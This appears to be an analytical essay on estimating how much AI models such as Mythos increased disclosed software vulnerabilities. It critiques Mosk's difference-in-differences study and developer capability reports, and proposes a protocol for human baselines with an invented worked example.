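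"High impact" means above the median on the part of the severity score that rates possible damage, so the category is broader than a High rating. The standard errors are around 0.2, too large to rank the types, but nothing suggests that the rise consists of minor bugs. AI finds memory-safety flaws most easily because they crash the program, but the rise also includes flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks.

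The firms might also have been clearing a backlog. If so, many of the new records would have long gaps between reservation and publication. Mosk found a sharp rise in records published within three months of reservation and no change in those published later. The median gap at Glasswing firms fell from 75 days to 22. However, a firm might wait until its fix is ready before reserving an identifier, as Mosk points out, so a bug it found internally long ago could look new.

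The shorter waits would also have raised the count temporarily. If every wait had shrunk by 53 days, the six months after launch would have included about 53 extra days of finds, or 29% more. That is too little to explain a doubling. The number of long waits also held steady, which suggests that older reports were not being processed much faster.

The identity of the finders is the most direct evidence that access mattered, and it also raises the biggest doubt.

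| Finder | Per firm per month before | After | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's own team | 3.9 | 31.9 | 32% |
| Outside finders | 17.9 | 54.0 | 42% |
| Unknown | 7.3 | 29.7 | 26% |

Internal finds grew eightfold, as one would expect if security teams had a powerful new tool. But outside finds tripled and contributed more to the overall rise. Relative to the Chinese firms, the estimate for outside finds is 0.650 and highly significant. Most outside finders had no access to Mythos, so much of this growth must have another cause. Public AI models, or the publicity around the launch, may have drawn people to famous products. A few outside finders may have had access, since the category includes AI laboratories and other companies.

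Outside reports can serve as a control for everything except access. Internal finds grew 2.7 times as much as outside reports. This method avoids the Chinese comparison but has its own flaw, because a firm's internal search also affects what outsiders report.

### Why the human baseline moved

Mosk followed 7,237 outside people and teams credited with at least one vulnerability published in 2024. He calculated the share of each one's 2024 finds that were in Glasswing firms' code, then tracked their credits from January 2025 to September 2026. The gap between the two periods reduces regression to the mean.

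After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than we would expect based on researchers without that history. The 95% interval is wide, from 7% to 80% fewer. The same researchers reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese firms' code and were just as likely to be active in a given month. Mosk concludes that specialists moved to code where they did not have to compete with Mythos.

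The 57% is a relative figure, and it does not mean that outsiders as a whole reported less to these firms. The former specialists fell behind while many other people began reporting flaws to them. In Glasswing code, flaws found only by newcomers, meaning people without a credit in 2024, quadrupled, while flaws with at least one finder credited in 2024 roughly doubled.

The bugs people found in Glasswing code after April therefore can't be used to estimate the rate without AI. Counting only the specialists' reduced output would make the baseline too low and inflate a rate ratio by a factor of 2.3. Counting all outside reports would probably make the baseline too high, because many outsiders now use AI. Google encourages this and has announced a file of instructions that researchers can give their AI agents to help find relevant bugs (Bawa, 2026, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*).

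Several things besides competition from Mythos could explain the specialists' decline. An outsider usually gets no credit for a flaw that a firm has already found, so their credits can fall even if they search as hard as before. Google also changed its rewards. By March 2026 it had received more Chrome bug reports than in all of 2025, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), and it redirected its bounty programme towards flaws that its own search was missing. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes the company as saying it was reducing some Chrome and Android rewards, although it expected to pay out more in total. Mosk adds that the specialists' finds in Glasswing code were already declining gradually during 2025.

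In one large Chrome update, SecurityWeek counted 10 flaws reported by outsiders among about 90 high-severity ones, and about 40 among more than 300 less serious ones. By mid-2026, outside reports made up only the small share of Chrome flaws left after Google's own search, though a year earlier an analyst might reasonably have used them as the human baseline.

In the same data, a typical researcher finds few vulnerabilities. The 18,650 people and teams credited with at least one before the launch averaged 0.15 a month over 34 months, or fewer than two a year, with credit for each flaw split among its finders. They had a credit in only 6.1% of months. The standard deviation was 2.1, fourteen times the average, so a few very productive finders account for much of the total.

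By that measure, an AI system with 30 finds a month would equal 200 researchers. That comparison would be very misleading, because credits do not show how many hours people spent searching, and many may search only occasionally. The average also leaves out people who searched and found nothing, and the 27% of vulnerabilities whose finder is unknown. It is useful for predicting how many reports a crowd of a given size will send, but it does not measure how much a skilled researcher finds per day of work.

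### Did attackers use the extra flaws?

Publishing more flaws could help attackers, who may use them before customers install the fixes. Relative to the Chinese firms, the share of Glasswing vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. The share that attackers were already exploiting when the flaws became public fell by about 70%.

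The *number* of exploited vulnerabilities at the Glasswing firms did not change relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Before the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited roughly 6.5 of them (1.9%) within three months. If disclosures double and attackers still exploit 6.5, the exploited share falls to about 1% without any attack having been prevented, an effect Mosk calls dilution.

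In the body of the paper, he describes the fall in the share only as suggestive. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks, but they are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction. The Chinese comparison group is especially small, with eight exploited flaws against 59 at the Glasswing firms. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also appears later, at a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for Glasswing products.

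The abstract goes further and concludes that AI helped defenders find and fix flaws "before attackers exploited them". That is true of most of the added flaws, but nobody knows whether attackers would ever have found them. Showing that they would have requires a fall in the number of flaws attackers exploit before disclosure, and Mosk found none. He expects any fall to be delayed, because attackers probably prepared most of the 2026 attacks before the launch.

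### How well does the design hold up?

With only 13 treated firms, standard formulas can make the results look too precise. Mosk therefore also estimated the effect separately for each Glasswing firm, and the average of the 13 estimates differed significantly from zero (*p* = 0.002). He calculated confidence intervals in twelve ways, and eleven of them exclude zero. Leaving out one firm at a time gives estimates from 0.691 (without Google) to 0.872 (without the Linux Foundation).

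I therefore think chance is an unlikely explanation. Other causes are harder to rule out, because all 13 firms are large US companies that joined a prominent security project in the same spring. No test based on differences among them can separate the model's effect from the effects of everything that came with it.

China's disclosure rules threaten this comparison less than one might expect. Since September 2021, vendors there have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not share details with foreign organisations other than the vendor. If the rules stayed the same, they lowered the Chinese count both before and after the launch, so their effect cancels out. Tighter rules in 2026 would have biased the result, but the Chinese firms' own issuers published more after the launch (62 records a month, up from 46), and so did independent issuers (123, up from 99).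 Mosk acknowledges that flaws the authorities withheld completely wouldn't appear in public data.

The Chinese series has other weaknesses. Five firms account for about two thirds of it. VulDB, an independent issuer, cut its output for Chinese products from 172 records in April to 18 in July, which would have made the Glasswing firms' lead look larger in those months. The Chinese firms also had almost no recorded internal finds before the launch, so the comparison subtracts almost nothing for internal finds, and the eightfold rise is effectively a before-and-after figure.

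Mosk's estimate is relative to the other AI tools that firms had, so it depends on how good those were. Chinese firms had domestic models such as DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. Mosk argues that these were far behind Mythos, citing ExploitBench, on which Mythos scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. But that test measures how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI found clear evidence that Mythos was a major advance at building such attacks and much weaker evidence that it was better at finding flaws.

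The firms with early access to Mythos could also use other models. Early in 2026 Google built a system around its own Gemini models to search all of Chrome for flaws, and later added other companies' models. The number of flaws marked "reported by Google" rose from 16 in one mid-April update to 100 in the 5 May update, according to SecurityWeek's *Google’s Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI*. Google did not tell SecurityWeek which model had found them. Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined, but an unknown share of those bugs would have been found without Mythos.

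Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits alongside access, so Epoch AI suggests that higher spending may explain much of the spike. Mosk's estimate combines changes in effort and yield, so it would look the same whether Mythos found more flaws per dollar or the firms simply spent far more on searching. The combined effect may be the right measure for a government deciding whether early access helps defenders, but judging how good the model is would require knowing each firm's spending.

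Finally, the data cover only disclosed vulnerabilities. When Anthropic launched Mythos, it wrote that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, but Glasswing's partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Mosk reasonably treats his figure as a lower bound on the effect on discovery. He found no slowdown in fixing, but that test could include only published flaws.

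### Interrupted time series and synthetic controls

Analysts without a suitable comparison group can use an interrupted time series, which extends a group's own past trend beyond the event:

log(*μ*ₜ) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × Afterₜ + *d* × (months since the event)

As in the forecasting model for CVE records, *μ*ₜ is the expected count, *a* is the level and *b* is the trend. Afterₜ is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, so *c* is any sudden jump at the event. The last term is zero until the event, so *d* is any change in the trend from then on.

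The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, studied whether China's disclosure rules had reduced research from Chinese finders, using a simple time-series analysis of the Chinese companies that vendors credited in their patch reports. SC Media's *Stats say Chinese researchers are not deterred by China’s vulnerability law* reported very little change at most vendors, but Microsoft's count fell from 59 vulnerabilities in one month to 11 in the next, around the time the law was announced. The analysts could not tell whether the law was responsible, because other things were changing in China and nobody outside Microsoft knew when finders had reported the flaws.

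A study of Glasswing would face the same difficulty. Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026) reported that vulnerability reports across GitHub quadrupled between January and March 2026 compared with the previous 90 days, and the number of reporters more than doubled. A study that used a trend fitted to 2025 as its baseline would attribute that surge to the launch, even though the surge came first.

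A synthetic control compares one treated firm with a weighted average of several untreated firms. The analyst chooses weights that add up to 1 so that the average follows the treated firm as closely as possible before the event, then checks whether the two diverge afterward. In this invented example, each firm's count in the first quarter is set to 100.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | After access |
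|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated firm | 100 | 110 | 120 | 240 |
| Untreated firm A | 100 | 120 | 140 | 150 |
| Untreated firm B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Half A, half B | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |

The average of A and B grew like the treated firm, though neither did alone. The estimated rate ratio is 240 ÷ 130, or 1.85. To judge whether chance could produce such a gap, the analyst repeats the comparison for each untreated firm as if it had received access, and counts how often a gap at least as large appears.

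With Mosk's firms, this would work only on indexed counts like those in the example, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest member and Microsoft averaged more vulnerabilities than any comparison firm. Before the launch, Microsoft averaged 99.6 a month, compared with 64.1 for Adobe, the largest non-Chinese comparison firm, and 41.5 for Tenda, the largest Chinese one. Including Oracle in the weighted average would be risky, because its count rose sharply in the summer, possibly in part because of Mythos. If Anthropic named the organisations that joined in June, analysts could exclude them from the comparison group, or use them as a second experiment and check whether their disclosures rose when they got access.

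## How capability reports state a baseline and how to build a better one

Outside analysts have to assemble a baseline from public records, but a developer could record one while running an AI search. The developer knows which projects it searched, what that cost and where it found nothing. Reports from 2026 give part of this information, but they mostly feature comparisons with earlier models rather than with people.

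### Two developers' reports

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of Mythos and was published the day the company announced Mythos. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from 4 November, covers one automated search of the Linux kernel for flaws that let an ordinary user gain "root" access, which means full control of the machine. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives many of the detailed figures.

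| | Anthropic, April | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | About 1,000 repositories in one test; OpenBSD, the video library FFmpeg, the Linux kernel and others in a wider search | The Linux kernel |
| Failures | No crash at about 91% of entry points; no remote exploit for Linux | 584 of 2,308 candidates did not reproduce |
| Computing cost | Under $20,000 for OpenBSD, about $10,000 for FFmpeg | $1.21 million |
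| Human time | A small team over several weeks | Ten days of running and analysis, with people reviewing results before reporting them |
| Validity | Reviewers agreed with the model's severity rating on 89% of 198 reports | 948 distinct flaws with a working root exploit |
| Comparison | Two earlier models on the same entry points | An earlier model's run in July |

Neither entry for human time gives a number of hours, so readers can't calculate from these entries how many bugs were found per hour of human work.

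Anthropic's test on the 1,000 repositories has the best design. The company regularly runs its models on about 7,000 entry points (places where a program takes in data) in projects that OSS-Fuzz covers. Each model gets one run per entry point, and Anthropic grades the worst crash on five tiers, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers, assuming those tiers do not overlap. Mythos produced 595, or 2.2 to 2.4 times as many. It also produced ten crashes in the top tier, where the older models had none.

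The results cover all the entry points, including those where nothing happened, so the ratio does not depend on choosing promising targets afterwards. However, it counts crashes rather than confirmed vulnerabilities. Running each project's fuzzer on the same entry points at the same cost would add a comparison without AI.

Anthropic also searched for unknown flaws, partly because Mythos had nearly reached the maximum score on its benchmarks. Such a search avoids contamination but can't measure recall, so the cost and the failures matter more. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues rightly warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight.

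Their early severity figures have been less reliable. They projected more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities from the 89% agreement on 198 reports. By November, outside firms had agreed with only 170 of the model's 302 critical ratings (56%). The 89% covered every severity level, so agreement on the critical ratings alone could have been poor from the start.

### What to divide 948 by

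OpenAI's search produced 2,308 candidates and reproduced 1,724 of them. Its agents wrote 1,169 working root exploits, which represented 948 distinct flaws after OpenAI removed variants. A working exploit on a standard Linux installation is strong proof that a flaw is real, even before a maintainer has looked at it.

In July, a run with GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 such flaws for $513,690. The October run found 5.7 times as many but cost 2.4 times as much, so it found about 2.4 times as many flaws per dollar. Higher spending and a higher yield per dollar therefore contributed about equally to the increase. If each additional flaw costs more to find than the last, the newer model would find more than 2.4 times as many flaws as the older one on an equal budget. The runs also searched different kernel versions, so running both models on the same version would give a cleaner comparison.

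TechSpot (2026) reported that before the surge, each kernel release from version 6.9 to 6.19 fixed about 500 flaws with CVE identifiers. At roughly one release every nine weeks, the baseline is about 79 flaws in the ten days OpenAI gave for its run and analysis.

| OpenAI's count | Divided by one release (500) | Divided by ten days (79) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,724 reproduced flaws | 3.4 | 22 |
| 948 root flaws | 1.9 | 12 |
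| 61 with a fix already in the kernel | 0.12 | 0.8 |

The possible ratios run from 0.12 to 22, and none is quite right. The 500 includes many flaws that would never give anyone root access, because the kernel's developers assign identifiers freely. The best denominator for the 948 would be the number of flaws giving root access that people used to find. A counterfactual baseline for October would also be higher than the historical one, because recent releases have fixed nearly 2,000 flaws each.

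News coverage added to the confusion by describing different stages. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reported both the 1,724 and 948 figures. The headline of *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) states that the model patched nearly 1,000 issues, but it had only proposed patches for most of them.

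Some of the 948 may also be rediscoveries. At the end of the ten days, 61 had a fix in the kernel, 43 had one in preparation and 299 were under public discussion, together 43% of the total. Radar Digital notes that these figures partly reflect independent work by Linux developers. Listing who first reported each flaw, and when, would show how many OpenAI's system found first.

### Benchmark tables and lists of finds

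Benchmark results released with new models also tend to compare models with one another. On CyberGym, in which an agent reproduces a flaw from a description, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The Decoder printed a similar table from OpenAI, in which GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. These scores help track progress between models, but comparing the models with people would require human scores on the same tasks.

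Public lists of AI discoveries have a different gap because they omit searches that found nothing. Outsiders can use the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative's list, which supplied part of Garrity's total of 1,061 AI-assisted finds, to help count what AI systems have found across many developers. But if the list doubled in length, they couldn't tell from the list alone whether AI systems had become twice as productive or developers had searched twice as many projects.

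Another Berkeley project shows how much the missing entries could matter. NYU's *AI agents are getting better at writing code* reports that researchers tested models on 188 codebases with CyberGym and found 17 new bugs. If all 17 were in those codebases, the models found no new bugs in at least 171 of them. A list of finds would contain only the 17 bugs, so readers could not calculate a success rate unless each developer also registered its searches.

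### Standards for a human baseline

The most detailed rules for reporting a human baseline come from tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a developer should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how it recruited them. It should also describe the resources they could use and any differences between their test and the model's.

STREAM also requires an explanation if the developer summarises the human results differently from the model's. This matters because people's results vary. The best professionals in the ARTEMIS study had nearly twice as many valid findings as the average professional. A developer that reports its model's best run out of ten should compare it with the best result from ten people, not their average.

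A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, then offer another reference point, such as an earlier model's score or an expert judgment. Carlini and colleagues give an informal example of expert judgment when they write that Mythos took hours to produce exploits that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. Such an estimate can serve as a baseline only if the developer reports who the experts were and how they made it.

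A historical baseline needs slightly different rules, because nobody recruited the people who reported a project's past vulnerabilities, and nobody recorded their hours. The developer can instead state the record's source and dates, the maintainers' rules for counting vulnerabilities, and any changes in those rules.

Lbath and colleagues rank a system as less autonomous if a person has to prepare each target or step in when it gets stuck, but not if a person only checks the results afterwards. Both kinds of work cost money, so a report should give the hours for each separately.

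Publishing a standard does not ensure that developers follow it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. All three included some of the recommended details, but often inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) puts more weight on what happens before a test, including a published plan, a pilot and checks that outsiders can verify. The plan is especially important for bug-hunting because a developer can easily choose the projects, dates and units after seeing the results.

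### A protocol

The following steps combine these standards with the comparisons that analysts have made from public data.

1. Fix the list of projects and the search dates before starting. Otherwise, the developer could extend a search that is going well or drop a project that yields nothing.
2. Count finds the way the project has always counted them. If its maintainers put related bugs under one identifier, they should do the same with the AI finds. The same people should rate the severity of old and new finds.
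3. Forecast how many confirmed finds the project would have without the AI system, using only earlier data, and give an interval.
4. Save a copy of the code as it stands at the start. Run the project's fuzzer and an earlier model on that copy with the same budget. If they also find many new flaws, the code was probably easy to search.
5. Name similar projects that the system will not search, and use the change in their counts to correct the forecast. Check whether researchers have moved to them from the searched projects, since that would raise the baseline.
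6. Log all model and computing costs, including failed runs, and the hours people spend preparing, supervising and checking.
7. Report the result for every project on the list, including those with no confirmed finds.
8. Follow each report for the same length of time before counting it, and correct the count if maintainers later reject or merge findings.

Running both models on the same code in step 4 shows how much the new model improves on the earlier one. The comparison projects in step 5 show what else changed during the search, such as more people looking for bugs with public AI tools.

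### A worked example

This example is entirely invented. An image library called Tarnlight is one of six projects on a developer's list, and the search runs from 1 April to 30 June.

Over the previous two years, Tarnlight's maintainers confirmed 36 vulnerabilities, or 4.5 a quarter. The quarterly counts ranged from 2 to 7, no more variation than expected from a Poisson distribution. The developer therefore forecasts 4.5 confirmed vulnerabilities for the search period, with a 95% prediction interval of 1 to 9.

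The AI system then reports 160 candidates.

| Step | Findings left |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 160 |
| After removing repeats | 120 |
| Maintainers accept as real bugs | 70 |
| Maintainers accept as vulnerabilities | 28 |
| New to the project | 24 |
| After grouping related flaws as the project usually does | 20 |

Other finders report five more vulnerabilities in the same quarter, so the total with the AI system is 25. The comparison group is five similar libraries, which together had 160 confirmed vulnerabilities in the previous two years, or 20 a quarter, and 30 during the search. Their rate rose by half, so the counterfactual baseline for Tarnlight is 4.5 × 1.5 = 6.75.

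rate ratio = 25 ÷ 6.75 = 3.7

Dividing the 160 candidates by the historical average of 4.5 would have given about 36, almost ten times as much. The system made 20 of the finds, which leaves five, but without it the total would have been about seven, so it added only about 18.

The ratio depends on four counts, and each of them could have been different by chance. If all four follow Poisson distributions, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is:

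√(1/25 + 1/36 + 1/30 + 1/160) = 0.33

For a 95% interval, the analyst divides and multiplies the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.33), or about 1.9, which gives a range of 1.9 to 7.0. Adding more comparison projects would narrow this to 2.2 to 6.2 at best, because Tarnlight's own counts are small.

This calculation assumes that flaws arrive independently. If reports often come in batches and the variance is twice as large, the interval widens to between 1.5 and 9.2. The interval would also be too narrow if growth differed a lot among the five comparison libraries. The developer should choose the method for the interval in step 3, before it knows which method makes the result look better.

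On the saved copy of the code, an earlier model with the same $12,000 budget finds nine new vulnerabilities, and the fuzzer finds three. The developer could then write:

> From April to June, while our AI system was searching, finders reported 25 vulnerabilities that Tarnlight's maintainers confirmed within 90 days. This is 3.7 times the number expected without the system (95% interval 1.9 to 7.0).

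It could add that the system made 20 of those finds and that two of the six projects had no confirmed finds. It could also state how much money and how many staff hours the search took, and what the earlier model and the fuzzer found. If the maintainers later discover that two of the 20 were duplicates, the total falls to 23 and the ratio to 3.4, and the developer should correct the published figure.

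### Does the human rate matter if a model is dangerous?

One objection to using a human baseline is that a model can be dangerous regardless of how many flaws people find. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI placed its Astra model in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This explanation doesn't include the rate at which people find flaws.

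Turning flaws into attacks may be a greater danger than discovering them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers without security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one the next morning. A model that found flaws only as fast as a skilled team would have a rate ratio of 1 against that team, but it could still give many untrained people the abilities of experts.

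The objection is right about when to restrict a model. A developer that has seen its model break into well-protected systems unaided should not wait for a rate ratio before adding safeguards. But even that test relies partly on how people have performed, because much of the evidence that a system is well protected is that skilled people have attacked it and mostly failed. Breaking into software nobody had examined would be much weaker evidence of danger.

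For the untrained engineers, the relevant baseline is what they could have done in one night without the model, which was probably very little. A comparison with experts would miss the risk that the model lets untrained people do much more than they could alone. Experts are still the right baseline for maintainers who need to know how many more reports to prepare for, or for a company deciding whether to spend money on an AI search or on more security staff.

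### What is feasible under embargo

Another objection is that developers cannot run or publish a careful study while dangerous flaws remain unpatched. This is why, in April, Anthropic could describe very few of the flaws Mythos had found. Naming a project in which a model has found many flaws could also show attackers where to look.

Not every project wants to keep bug reports secret. Tom's Hardware quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, as writing that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret". Most of the protocol still works for projects that do keep reports private.

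| Part of the protocol | Under embargo |
|---|---|
| Project list, dates, forecasts and comparison projects | Publish a hash now and the text later |
| Fuzzer and earlier model | Run at any time on the saved copy |
| Costs and staff hours | Publish totals |
| Projects with no finds | Publish the number, without names |
| Confirmed finds and severity | Publish totals as maintainers decide |
| Overlap with other finders | Mostly wait until the flaws are public |

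Anthropic already publishes hashes of its findings, and a developer could do the same with its plan. The developer would need to add a long random string to the text before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could guess likely lists of projects, hash each one and see which matched.

When the work is urgent, it is better to postpone some steps than to skip them. A developer can search for bugs and report them first, then run the fuzzer and the earlier model on the saved code months later, without internet access.

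A developer can create a comparison group without making projects wait longer on average, because it can't search and report everything at once anyway. Outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of Anthropic's candidate vulnerabilities by November, for example. If a developer has a hundred equally important projects and can handle only ten a month, it can search them in random order and compare those it has searched with those still waiting. Projects that attackers are already targeting should go first and stay out of the comparison.
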